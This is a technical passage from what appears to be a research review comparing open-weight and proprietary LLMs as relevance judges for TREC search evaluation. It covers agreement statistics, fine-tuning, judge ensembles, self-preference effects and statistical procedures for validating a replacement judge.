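TREC 2025 had a potential conflict of this sort. The organisers gave teams a reference list of results, made by merging two fast searches and re-ranking the merged list with RankQwen3-32B. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was also one of the five judges in the ensemble. The organisers submitted the re-ranked list as a run, and it came seventh under both the ensemble's labels and NIST's. Compared with what appears to be the same merged list without re-ranking, it scored 0.045 higher in nDCG@30 under NIST's labels and 0.040 higher under the ensemble's. If the Qwen3 judge favoured the related re-ranker, the effect didn't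 show once its labels were combined with those of four other judges. This is one run on 22 narratives, so it can't rule out a small preference, and it doesn't show what would have happened with Qwen3 as the only judge.

### TREC's contest for judges

Most of the evidence above comes from one or two judges at a time, and much of it from systems several years old. TREC set up the Auto-Judge track to compare judges on new systems. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues point out in the proposal, *TREC Auto-Judge*, that each TREC track had picked its own judge with little evidence that it was the best choice. Under their plan, other tracks hand over their participants' runs before anybody has labelled them, so no model can have memorised the labels. Teams submit judges that score the runs, and the organisers rank the judges by how well they match the assessors' results once those exist. Teams can submit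 working code as well as scores, which lets the organisers run the same judge later on new data or on text altered to fool it. The organisers also plan to measure circularity and self-preference.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on TREC 2025 runs in which judges graded whole RAG answers instead of labelling the relevance of retrieved passages. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, used UMBRELA's prompt on two of the tracks and a similar one-question prompt on DRAGUN, a track about helping readers assess news articles. A third judge used a formula based on keyword matches and length, with no language model. The table shows tau between each judge's ranking of the systems and the track's official ranking.

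| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME (reports with citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword formula | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

These values are far below the 0.9 common for passages. A single grade for a whole answer is a crude substitute for the official scores, which count the key facts an answer covers. On DRAGUN the formula beat both models, so a judge's success on one task does not reliably predict its success on another.

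Llama did better than Qwen only on RAGTIME, where the gap was 0.02 for coverage of key facts and 0.07 for a score that also counts citation support. Farzi and colleagues call this unsurprising because another Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B, had produced RAGTIME's official scores. When a model produces the reference labels, self-preference can therefore affect the choice of judge as well as the choice of search system.

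The first full TREC Auto-Judge contest took place in autumn 2026. According to its website, the organisers released runs from two TREC 2026 tracks on August 26 and extended the deadline for submitting judges to October 14. They will score the entries against manual assessments, which are due after the TREC 2026 conference.

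## How do open-weight judges compare with proprietary ones on the same passages?

Large open-weight judges agree with assessors about as well as the proprietary judges they would replace. Small ones agree noticeably less well unless they are fine-tuned or several are combined. Most of the evidence comes from three tests in which many models labelled passages that TREC's assessors had also labelled. All three cover few queries, and their newest models date from August 2025.

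### One prompt, five models

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* by Farzi and Dietz makes the simplest comparison, keeping UMBRELA's prompt fixed and changing the model. Each cell covers the Deep Learning data from 2019 (43 queries), 2020 (54 queries) and 2023 (25 queries).

| Judge | Four-grade kappa | Binary kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.361 / 0.351 / 0.308 | 0.499 / 0.450 / 0.418 | 0.893 / 0.943 / 0.911 |
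| DeepSeek V3 | 0.360 / 0.358 / 0.262 | 0.518 / 0.426 / 0.371 | 0.898 / 0.940 / 0.929 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.266 / 0.247 / 0.233 | 0.447 / 0.344 / 0.391 | 0.869 / 0.911 / 0.946 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.108 / 0.115 / 0.187 | 0.244 / 0.187 / 0.315 | 0.894 / 0.870 / 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.050 / 0.036 / 0.062 | 0.292 / 0.231 / 0.209 | 0.862 / 0.717 / 0.868 |

DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o almost exactly on four-grade kappa in 2019 and 2020 and trailed it by 0.046 in 2023. LLaMA-3.3-70B was about 0.1 behind in the first two years, and the two smallest models were far behind every year.

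The choice of model affects tau much less than kappa. On the 2019 data, replacing GPT-4o with LLaMA-3-8B lowered four-grade kappa by 0.25 but did not lower tau. On the 2023 data, which has 595 pairs of search systems (35 systems), GPT-4o's labels reversed the order of about 26 pairs, LLaMA-3.3-70B's 16 and FLAN-T5-large's 39, although FLAN-T5-large's exact grades were barely better than chance. But FLAN-T5-large is not a safe choice even for ranking systems. On the 2020 data, its labels reversed about 242 of 1,711 pairs, five times as many as GPT-4o's.

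The 2023 row for GPT-4o may exaggerate its lead. Farzi and Dietz copied it from the UMBRELA paper, but their own 2023 figures come from a sample of 25 of that year's 82 queries. If the UMBRELA paper used all 82, the two sets of figures don't cover the same passages. Another team ran UMBRELA with GPT-4o on those 25 queries and got kappas of 0.286 on four grades and 0.399 on binary labels. Compared with those scores, DeepSeek V3 is 0.024 behind on four grades, and LLaMA-3.3-70B's binary kappa of 0.391 is nearly the same.

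Farzi and Dietz treat the 2023 data as their main test because those labels are less likely to have been in a model's training data. The labels for 2019 and 2020 had been public for years when OpenAI and DeepSeek trained these models, so the tie in those two years would be weaker evidence if both models had memorised some of them. Farzi and Dietz also say that DeepSeek V3 was trained with data that GPT-4o generated. That might explain some of the similarity, and it would make DeepSeek V3 a poor independent check on GPT-4o's labels.

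Research groups can't always run open-weight models on their own hardware. Farzi and Dietz ran the two small models on their own NVIDIA A40 graphics card but used a hosting company, Together, for DeepSeek V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B. They put DeepSeek V3 at about 145 billion parameters, but DeepSeek reports 671 billion, far too many for one such card. For a group that wants an open-weight judge to keep documents private, the LLaMA-3.3-70B row is therefore more relevant than the DeepSeek one.

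Results on other collections are mixed. On the Brazilian norms in *NormasTCU*, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least lenient of the three models, so it probably came closest to the experts' judgments. On Alaofi and colleagues' web passages, however, LLaMA-3-70B did much worse than GPT-4o.

### Forty-two label sets for the same passages

The 25 queries that Farzi and Dietz used for 2023 are the test set of the LLMJudge challenge at SIGIR 2024. The challenge's 42 label sets, 16 from proprietary models and 26 from open-weight ones, cover the same 4,423 labelled passages. The table groups the label sets by the models that Rahmani and colleagues list and gives the lowest and highest result in each group.

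| Model | Label sets | Four-grade kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.87–0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.91–0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 0.08–0.17 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B and 70B combined | 3 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 5 | 0.15–0.28 | 0.84–0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | 10 | 0.18–0.21 | 0.89–0.95 |
| FLAN-T5-large with help from GPT-3.5 | 7 | 0.06–0.17 | 0.83–0.91 |

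Within each company's models, newer or larger models have higher kappa. Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning had a higher kappa than every GPT-3.5 set, and the one Llama-3-70B set falls in the middle of the GPT-4o range. GPT-4o has no advantage on tau, which measures how closely a set's ranking of the systems matches the assessors' ranking. Its best set scored 0.91, lower than several sets from Llama-3-8B.

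Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the open-weight label sets tend to be more stable than the proprietary ones. Four-grade kappa varies about equally in the two groups, from 0.06 to 0.28 for the open-weight sets and from 0.08 to 0.29 for the proprietary ones. Each group mixes strong models with weak ones, so the spread is a poor indicator of whether the weights are public.

A team from RMIT University in Melbourne used the same method with three models, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison in the challenge. Each model first classifies the passage as relevant or irrelevant. It then grades the passage three times, and the rounded average becomes the label.

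| Model | Four-grade kappa | Binary kappa | Tau | Passages called relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.239 | 0.396 | 0.897 | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.265 | 0.392 | 0.935 | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.201 | 0.319 | 0.888 | 28% |

The RMIT team wrote that GPT-4o appeared to be the best model in their experience, but in the official results Llama-3-70B did slightly better on four-grade labels and on tau, and the two were level on binary labels. Compared with the assessors, who called 27% of the passages relevant, GPT-4o was a little strict and Llama-3-70B very lenient. GPT-4o lost agreement at the bottom of the scale, giving a 0 to 69% of passages, while the assessors gave a 0 to 45%. A developer who wants to train a ranker might still prefer GPT-4o because it would mark fewer irrelevant passages as relevant.

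### What fine-tuning did

Two teams fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on labels that TREC's assessors made in earlier years. They also trained some versions on the challenge's development set, which has 7,263 labels for 25 other queries from the 2023 track. The last two rows show models without fine-tuning for comparison.

| Judge | Training labels | Four-grade kappa | Binary kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
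| Llama-3-8B, team h2oloo | TREC 2019–2022 | 0.282 | 0.390 | 0.918 |
| Llama-3-8B, team h2oloo | TREC 2019–2022 and development set | 0.259 | 0.328 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3-8B, team Prophet | development set | 0.182 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| Llama-3-8B, team Prophet | TREC 2019–2021 | 0.176 | 0.238 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3-8B, team Prophet | TREC 2019–2021 and development set | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.857 |
| GPT-4o with UMBRELA | none | 0.286 | 0.399 | 0.901 |
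| Llama-3-8B with Bing's prompt | none | 0.188 | 0.302 | 0.944 |

Fine-tuning can close the gap with GPT-4o, since the best fine-tuned model matches it at a small fraction of its likely size. The other four are worse, and Prophet's three have a lower kappa than the same model with only a prompt. Results vary widely even with similar training data. The h2oloo and Prophet models fine-tuned only on earlier TREC years have kappas of 0.282 and 0.176, although they differ only in one year of labels and the details of training.

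Both teams' models did worse when the development set was added to the earlier labels, even though the development labels come from the same year as the test. The mix of grades may explain this. Assessors gave a 0 to 62% of the development passages but only 45% of the test passages, and the extra training made both models harsher. The h2oloo model's zeros rose from 2,353 to 2,920 and Prophet's from 2,903 to 3,359, while the assessors gave 2,005. A third team suspected that the two sets of labels had been made in different ways. The classifier it trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse than the one it trained on the development set, with a binary kappa of 0.26 compared with 0.39.

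Rahmani and colleagues say that fine-tuning can give the highest agreement with people. One of their two examples is h2oloo's third entry, but their own list of methods describes it as GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The other, Prophet's second model, has the highest tau of all 42 sets but a kappa of 0.18.

The fine-tuned models also learned from labels that came from the same institute and used the same grade definitions as the test labels, an advantage a developer may lack. A model trained this way can pick up the labelers' habits, as Correia and colleagues' classifier did with one drilling expert. For a collection of legal or medical documents, a developer would first need someone to produce thousands of training labels.

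### Small models voting together

Combining the grades of several small models is a cheaper option. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same 25 queries with three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with its own prompt. Mistral-7B graded separate criteria, Gemma-7B used Bing's prompt, and Llama-3-8B first decided whether the passage was relevant and then graded it. Four versions used the most common grade. When all three models disagreed, one version picked one of the three grades at random, one took the highest, one took the lowest, and one averaged them. A fifth version always averaged the grades.

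| Judge | Four-grade kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.083 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.188 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.245 | 0.935 |
| The three together, five ways of combining | 0.250–0.262 | 0.940–0.961 |
| GPT-4o, two prompts | 0.239, 0.252 | 0.897, 0.901 |

The vote beat GPT-4o in this table, but the table omits GPT-4o's best results from the challenge, 0.286 with UMBRELA and 0.277 with worked examples. Both are slightly better than the vote on four grades. On binary labels, the version of the vote that averages the grades when all three models disagree matches UMBRELA with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.40 calculated from its published counts. The three models found 72% of the relevant passages, but only half of the passages they labeled relevant actually were.

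Voting raised kappa by between 0.005 and 0.017 over Llama-3-8B, the ensemble's best member, so most of the ensemble's quality came from that model. Random tie-breaking gave the highest kappa of the five methods, which suggests that the differences among them are mostly luck. A second experiment combined Llama-3-8B's votes from three prompts, whose separate kappas were 0.047, 0.174 and 0.237. The best version of that vote reached 0.244.

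One of the ensemble's three models may also be misidentified. The four figures for Gemma-7B (kappa, alpha, tau and a second rank correlation) match to four decimals those of a challenge label set that NIST made with Llama-3-8B and Bing's prompt. Two different models would hardly ever match that closely, so one of the two papers probably names the wrong model. If the error is in *JudgeBlender*, two of the three voters were Llama-3-8B, and the test is weaker evidence about mixing model families than it appears to be.

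### TREC 2025: longer queries and newer models

In 2025 the RAG track invited teams to submit relevance labels as a separate task. The organisers themselves submitted many sets of labels, generated with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. Upadhyay and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between the submitted labels and those that NIST's assessors had given to passages for 22 queries.

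One of that year's long queries asks about the societal impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business, and changes in equipment and training. The organisers had GPT-4.1 draft a list of each query's parts, called sub-narratives, and people checked the lists. On the 0 to 4 scale, a passage that covers one part in detail gets a 2, two or three parts get a 3, and four or more get a 4. A passage on college sport that discusses scholarships, racial integration and big business got a 4 because it covers four parts under the reference reading. A judge that found only three would give it a 3, and kappa on exact grades counts that as full disagreement. The kappas are therefore low for every judge and can't be compared with those from the 0 to 3 scale.

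The run names in the table show which prompts included the list of parts. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Judge | Weights | Kappa without the list | Kappa with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | open | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | open | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | open | 0.14 | 0.12 |
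| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | open | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | open | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | open | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | open | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | open | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 0.15 | 0.14 and 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | – | 0.10 |

An open-weight judge, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort with the list, has the highest kappa. But that is the best of six attempts with the model, compared with three for GPT-4.1 and one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with more attempts the best one is more likely to be high by luck. The average kappa is 0.155 over all six GPT-OSS-120B attempts and 0.16 over the three GPT-4.1 attempts. These two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro look equally good.

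Model size mattered, since GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.10. Reasoning effort had no consistent effect. GPT-OSS-120B did best at medium effort both with and without the list, but GPT-OSS-20B did best at high effort without the list and at low effort with it. More reasoning may push a judge towards higher grades, as Benescu and de Jong saw with GPT-OSS-20B, and on this scale a judge that finds one part too many gives the wrong grade.

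The list of parts raised kappa in four of the eight open-weight settings and lowered it in the other four, even though the assessors had graded with the same list. The average change was about zero. The list may help only a model that is strong enough to check each part carefully. GPT-OSS-120B's kappa rose by 0.04 to 0.05 at low and medium effort, while Qwen3's fell by 0.06 at its weakest setting.

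TREC's documents leave unclear which Qwen3 model produced the organisers' labels. *Qwen3-30B-Think* (2025), which describes one of the organisers' runs, gives the model as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The track overview instead lists a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model among the judges in the organisers' ensemble. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which one was used. The prompt is clearer, since *Qwen3-30B-Think* and TREC's *gpt_4-1* (2025) both describe it as a variant of UMBRELA's.

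According to TREC's *ensemble_umbrela1* (2025), the organisers also combined several label sets from open-weight and proprietary models by majority vote. The combined labels had a kappa of 0.18, which is better than most of the vote's likely members but no better than the best. Despite this low kappa, the organisers' ensemble had a tau of 0.92 over the 46 retrieval runs.

Upadhyay and colleagues also publish an agreement fraction for each set, but it is a poor basis for ranking judges. Two sets from the HLTCOE team have a fraction of 0.32, higher than those of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their kappas are 0.00 and 0.01. If the fraction is raw agreement, a judge could score that well by giving nearly every passage the most common grade. But it may not be raw agreement. Their overview refers to pairwise agreement, ties and disagreements, and it gives a fraction even for two sets that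 have no kappa. GPT-4.1's first set has a fraction of 0.18 and a kappa of 0.15. If the fraction were raw agreement, these figures would imply a chance agreement below 5%, which would be very unusual for two labellers using five grades.

### How large are the differences next to the error?

Neither the TREC 2025 table nor the other two tests include intervals around kappa. Farzi and Dietz treat differences of up to 0.01 in kappa or 0.005 in tau as negligible. That margin is much too narrow, and the label sets give some idea of how wide it should be.

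Running the same judge again barely changes its kappa. NIST submitted three repeats of Llama-3-8B with Bing's prompt to the LLMJudge challenge, and their kappas were 0.1877, 0.1874 and 0.1880.

The prompt matters far more. The seven GPT-4o sets in that challenge range from 0.239 to 0.286. One participant got 0.286 with numeric grades, 0.269 with words such as "highly relevant", and 0.274 by taking the lower of the two. GPT-4.1's two sets with the list of parts scored 0.14 and 0.19, and they differ by as much as most of the models do.

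The choice of queries is the hardest source of error to allow for. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), which is about matching pictures with captions rather than judging passages, reports a kappa of 0.51 for GPT-4o as judge, based on 3,456 labels. A bootstrap over queries gave an interval of 0.47 to 0.55. An error of about 0.04 either way is a reasonable guess for these tests too, though with only 22 or 25 queries it may be larger.

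The error of a difference between two judges is usually smaller than that, because both labelled the same passages and a hard query lowers both their scores. Search scores, though not kappas, give an idea of how much smaller. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, tested their system on 22 queries from the 2025 track. Its nDCG@30 was 0.604, with an interval from 0.539 to 0.667. One change to the system gained 0.005, with an upper bound of only 0.012. Pairing will probably help somewhat less with judges, because they may differ less uniformly than two versions of one system. A paired bootstrap on the 42 label sets released by the LLMJudge organisers would show how much it helps.

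The scores have an error of a few hundredths, so DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o are indistinguishable on all three years of data. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also indistinguishable in 2025. LLaMA-3.3-70B's deficit of about 0.1 in 2019 and 2020 is probably real with UMBRELA's prompt, but the RMIT result suggests that a different method could remove it. The gap between GPT-4o and the smallest models is certainly real when the models are only prompted.

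### Open-weight judges on other tasks

Tests of other kinds of judging cover far more models. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) tested 54 judges, 43 of them open-weight, on comparing a RAG system's answer with a reference answer and marking it right, partly right or wrong. Three experts marked 1,994 answers the same way, with a kappa of 0.801 between them. Three open-weight judges, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3-70B, had a kappa of 0.81 with the experts, just above GPT-4.5 at 0.806. GPT-4.1 reached 0.792, GPT-4o 0.728 and the chat version of GPT-5 0.720.

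Grading answers against a reference is easier than labelling relevance, because the reference tells the judge what to look for. Judges can't reach kappas near 0.8 on relevance. The results may also be biased towards the top-scoring judges, because Mixtral-8x22B and three Llama models wrote the answers, so the top judge graded some of its own work. Larger models did better only up to a point. Llama-3.2-1B was at chance, Qwen3-30B reached 0.780, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B reached 0.790.

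Norman and colleagues tested newer models on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa for seven of their 21 judges. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred. JudgeBench has 350 hard pairs in fields such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a good answer with a rejected one.

| Judge | Weights | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
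|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | proprietary | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |

Open-weight judges score close to the proprietary ones on MT-Bench and RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the best open-weight judge is 0.15 behind Claude Opus 4.6, and Llama 3.3 70B drops to twentieth place from fifth on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but not GPT-OSS-120B, so the comparison may favor GPT-OSS-120B. Deciding whether a passage answers a web query rarely takes as much reasoning as a hard mathematics problem, so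 the JudgeBench gap may not carry over to relevance. Still, the large changes in rank between benchmarks suggest that a ranking made for another task is a poor basis for choosing a relevance judge.

### Relevance judges from 2026

Relevance labels from 2026 models are scarce. Irankhah and colleagues collected some for their 22 development queries from the proprietary GPT-5.5 and two small open-weight models, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B. Across 26,341 paired labels, the judges gave the same grade 38% to 57% of the time, depending on which two were compared, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.60 to 0.74. The study had no human labels to check these against.

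Ministral was much more lenient than GPT-5.5, giving 76% of the documents a grade of 2 or more, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5. Because of this gap, their binary kappa at that cutoff can't exceed 0.47, even if they rank the documents in the same order. Without human labels, it is unclear which judge is more accurate, though LLM judges have mostly been too lenient.

Irankhah and colleagues asked whether GPT-5.6 Sol should re-rank the top 30 documents of their search system, and they scored the top 10 results with each judge's labels. The choice of judge would have changed the decision.

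| Labels from | nDCG@10 before re-ranking | nDCG@10 after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.574 | 0.627 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.635 | 0.620 |

An OpenAI judge scored the OpenAI re-ranker highest. Labels from the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B had counted most toward the original ordering, so any change to that order was likely to score worse on those labels. Both results could reflect self-preference, and the proprietary judge is no more neutral here than the open-weight one.

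The lack of human labels matters because a newer model doesn't always agree better with assessors. In the TREC 2025 table, GPT-5 scored 0.10 with the list of parts, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.14 and 0.19.

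## How do you replace a proprietary judge and check the result?

Published comparisons can shorten the list of candidates, but they don't show how a new judge will do on a developer's own queries and passages. Finding out takes a few hundred labels from people and eight steps:

1. Decide whether the labels will rank search systems, support an absolute score or train a model, and write down the largest loss of agreement that this use can bear.
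2. Sample passages across queries and grades.
3. Have two people label each passage.
4. Run the old and the new judge on the sample with one prompt.
5. Count the replies that the parser can't read.
6. Calculate three kappas (people with the old judge, people with the new judge, old judge with new judge). Subtract the first from the second, and put an interval around the difference by resampling queries.
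7. Rank the search systems again with the new judge's labels.
8. Compare the interval with the margin from step 1.

### Choosing and labelling the sample

Which errors matter depends on how the labels will be used. A uniformly lenient judge does little harm if the labels only rank systems, but it inflates reported figures such as the share of top results that are relevant. If the labels will train a ranker, someone should check the new judge's mistakes for patterns as well as count them.

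Passages for the same query aren't independent, so 300 passages from 50 queries give more information than 300 from five. The sample should also cover every grade. The assessors haven't graded anything yet, but the old judge has usually labelled the whole pool, so the developer can use its grades to choose the sample. The developer then weights each sampled passage by the number of pool passages it represents.

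The two people work independently, without seeing either judge's labels. At the TREC-8 rate of half a minute and 17 cents per label, 600 labels take five hours and cost about $100, though specialists charge more. The kappa between the two people roughly indicates how much agreement the task allows. To get each judge's overall kappa with people, you can average its kappas with the two.

Using the same prompt for both judges isolates the effect of the model, but that prompt may suit only the old judge. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which presents a framework for replacing models in commercial products, warns against evaluating a new model with a poorly suited prompt. The developer can therefore run the new judge again with its own prompt, tuned on queries outside the test sample, since tuning on the sample itself would make the judge look better than it is.

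### Unreadable replies and useless ones

If a judge gives unreadable replies mostly on difficult passages, dropping them inflates its kappa. It is safer to calculate kappa both without these replies and with each counted as a wrong label, and to report how many there were.

A judge can return a valid grade every time and still barely distinguish between the items it grades. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on scoring research proposals, a different task from relevance labelling. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave a single score to 93% of proposals. All 252 replies they checked were readable, and the model wrote specific comments on each proposal before giving its usual score.

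They suggest about 200 trial calls on items of known quality before any such update, with three possible findings:

- The scores have bunched together. Don't use the new judge.
- The order of items has changed by more than it does when the same judge runs twice. Score everything again with the new judge, or keep the old one.
- The scores have only moved up or down. Recalibrate them.

The order of these checks makes sense for relevance too, but one threshold doesn't carry over. Zhang and Yang treat it as a warning sign when more than half the scores are identical, but in TREC's 2020 data the human assessors gave 68% of passages a 0. So a relevance judge's grade frequencies need to be compared with those of human assessors. Recalibration also has limits, since a single formula for converting old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores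 changed.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer samples 300 passages, six for each of 50 queries, and decides in advance to accept a loss in binary kappa of at most 0.05.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Kappa, people with the old judge | 0.50 |
| Kappa, people with the new judge | 0.46 |
| Kappa, old judge with new judge | 0.71 |
| New minus old, against people | −0.04 |
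| 95% interval for the difference | −0.11 to 0.03 |
| Margin | −0.05 |

The interval comes from a bootstrap over queries that recalculates both kappas on each draw and subtracts one from the other.

The new judge passes only if the whole interval lies above −0.05, and the result shows it is too weak only if the whole interval lies below −0.05. The data are compatible with both a loss of 0.11 and a gain of 0.03, so the result is inconclusive and the developer needs a larger sample.

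The interval contains zero, so the judges don't differ significantly, but this doesn't show that the replacement is safe. A tiny test would nearly always give the same result. With ten queries instead of 50, the interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.12.

The interval narrows in proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so halving its width takes four times as many. If the two judges are equally good, about 200 queries and 1,200 passages would give the new one an 80% chance of passing. If the new judge is worse by 0.04, an 80% chance would take about 5,000 queries, and the developer would do better to look for another judge. The developer should fix the new sample size in advance, because adding passages until the judge passes makes a lucky pass more likely.

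Suppose the developer also has 12 search systems, and the two judges' labels reverse 3 of the 66 pairs, for a tau of 0.91. The reversals hardly matter if those pairs are in the middle of the ranking. If one reversal swaps the top two systems, the comparison doesn't show which judge is right. To find out, people would have to label the full top ten from both systems for a set of queries, because six labelled passages per query are too few to score a system's top ten.

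### Why agreement with the old judge isn't enough

It is tempting to skip the human labels and choose the candidate that agrees best with the old judge. Suppose the old judge gives the right binary label to 80 of 100 passages, and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Same label as the old judge | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every label, mistakes included | 100 | 80 |
| Corrects 15 of the old mistakes and makes 5 new ones | 80 | 90 |
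| Repeats all the old mistakes and makes 20 new ones | 80 | 60 |

Agreement with the old judge can't distinguish the best candidate replacement from the worst. It also unfairly favours a model trained on the old judge's output, because that model is likely to have picked up the same errors.

The kappa between the old and new judges still helps decide what to do with existing labels. If it is low, scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. Balog and colleagues recommend using the same judge, prompt and settings for every system in a comparison, and advise against using a model selectively to fill gaps in human labels. A developer who switches judges should relabel the old pools with the new one instead of mixing labels from both judges.

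### How large should the margin be?

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new judge is worse than the old one by more than a set amount. An equivalence test requires the two to be about the same, so it would reject a new judge for being better. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make this argument about replacing human annotators with models, and add that a small loss can be worth accepting because model labels are much cheaper.

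In the same paper, Omar and colleagues give a rule for how much loss to accept. By default, it allows disagreement among the labellers to rise by at most 10%, so the margin is wider for subjective tasks than for clear-cut ones. In the invented example, the old judge's disagreement with people is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and 10% of that is the margin of 0.05. They calibrated the rule by simulating a model replacing one member of a panel, so it is only a starting point when one judge replaces another. A developer who trains rankers on the labels might want a stricter margin than one who only compares systems.

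### The alternative annotator test

A different approach is to test whether the new judge could replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure for this that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Applied to relevance, it would work like this:

1. Set one assessor aside. For each passage, check whether the judge's label or that assessor's label matches more of the remaining assessors' labels. A tie counts for both.
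2. Calculate the share of passages on which the judge did at least as well, and the share on which the assessor did.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the assessor's share, because people cost more. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for each assessor, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it beats at least half the assessors.

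For example, suppose the judge does at least as well as the assessor on 84% of passages, and the assessor does at least as well as the judge on 90%. An ε of 0.10 lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%, so the judge passes if its four-point lead over that threshold is statistically significant. With three assessors, it has to pass against at least two of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets of text and image tasks. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o consistently beat open-weight ones such as Llama 3.1, but those models are now about two years old.

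The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than the margin. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed, rising to 95 when each judge had its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough, but they recommend the test only when agreement among people is at least 0.2.

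Both tests need three labels per passage, one more than the procedure above, so a developer could collect the third label for only part of the sample. Both also treat items as independent, but for relevance the resampling should draw whole queries, and 100 passages from five queries would be too few. A judge that passes is a defensible substitute for an assessor, regardless of how it compares with the old judge.

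### Correcting scores with a small human sample

A developer who wants an absolute score has a better option than trusting either judge. People label the results for a small number of queries, and the judge labels those and many more. The small set shows how far the judge's scores are off on average, and the developer subtracts that error from the large set's score. This is prediction-powered inference, which Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, brought to search evaluation. If $U(q)$ is the score for a query from people's labels and $\hat U(q)$ the score from the judge's, the corrected estimate is

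$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat U(q_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(U(q_i)-\hat U(q_i)\bigr)$$

where the judge has labelled all $N$ queries and people have labelled $n$ of them. The 95% interval extends either way by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the standard deviation of the judge's error across queries and $\sigma_{\text{judge}}$ that of its scores.

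In a hypothetical example, the judge calls 72% of top-ten results relevant over 1,000 queries. On 40 of those queries, people call 58% relevant and the judge 70%. The judge therefore overestimates relevance by 12 points, and subtracting this from 72% gives a corrected figure of 60%. If the standard deviation across queries is 15 points for the judge's error and 25 points for the scores, the 95% interval is 55% to 65%. The 40 human-labelled queries alone would give 58%, plus or minus 8 points.

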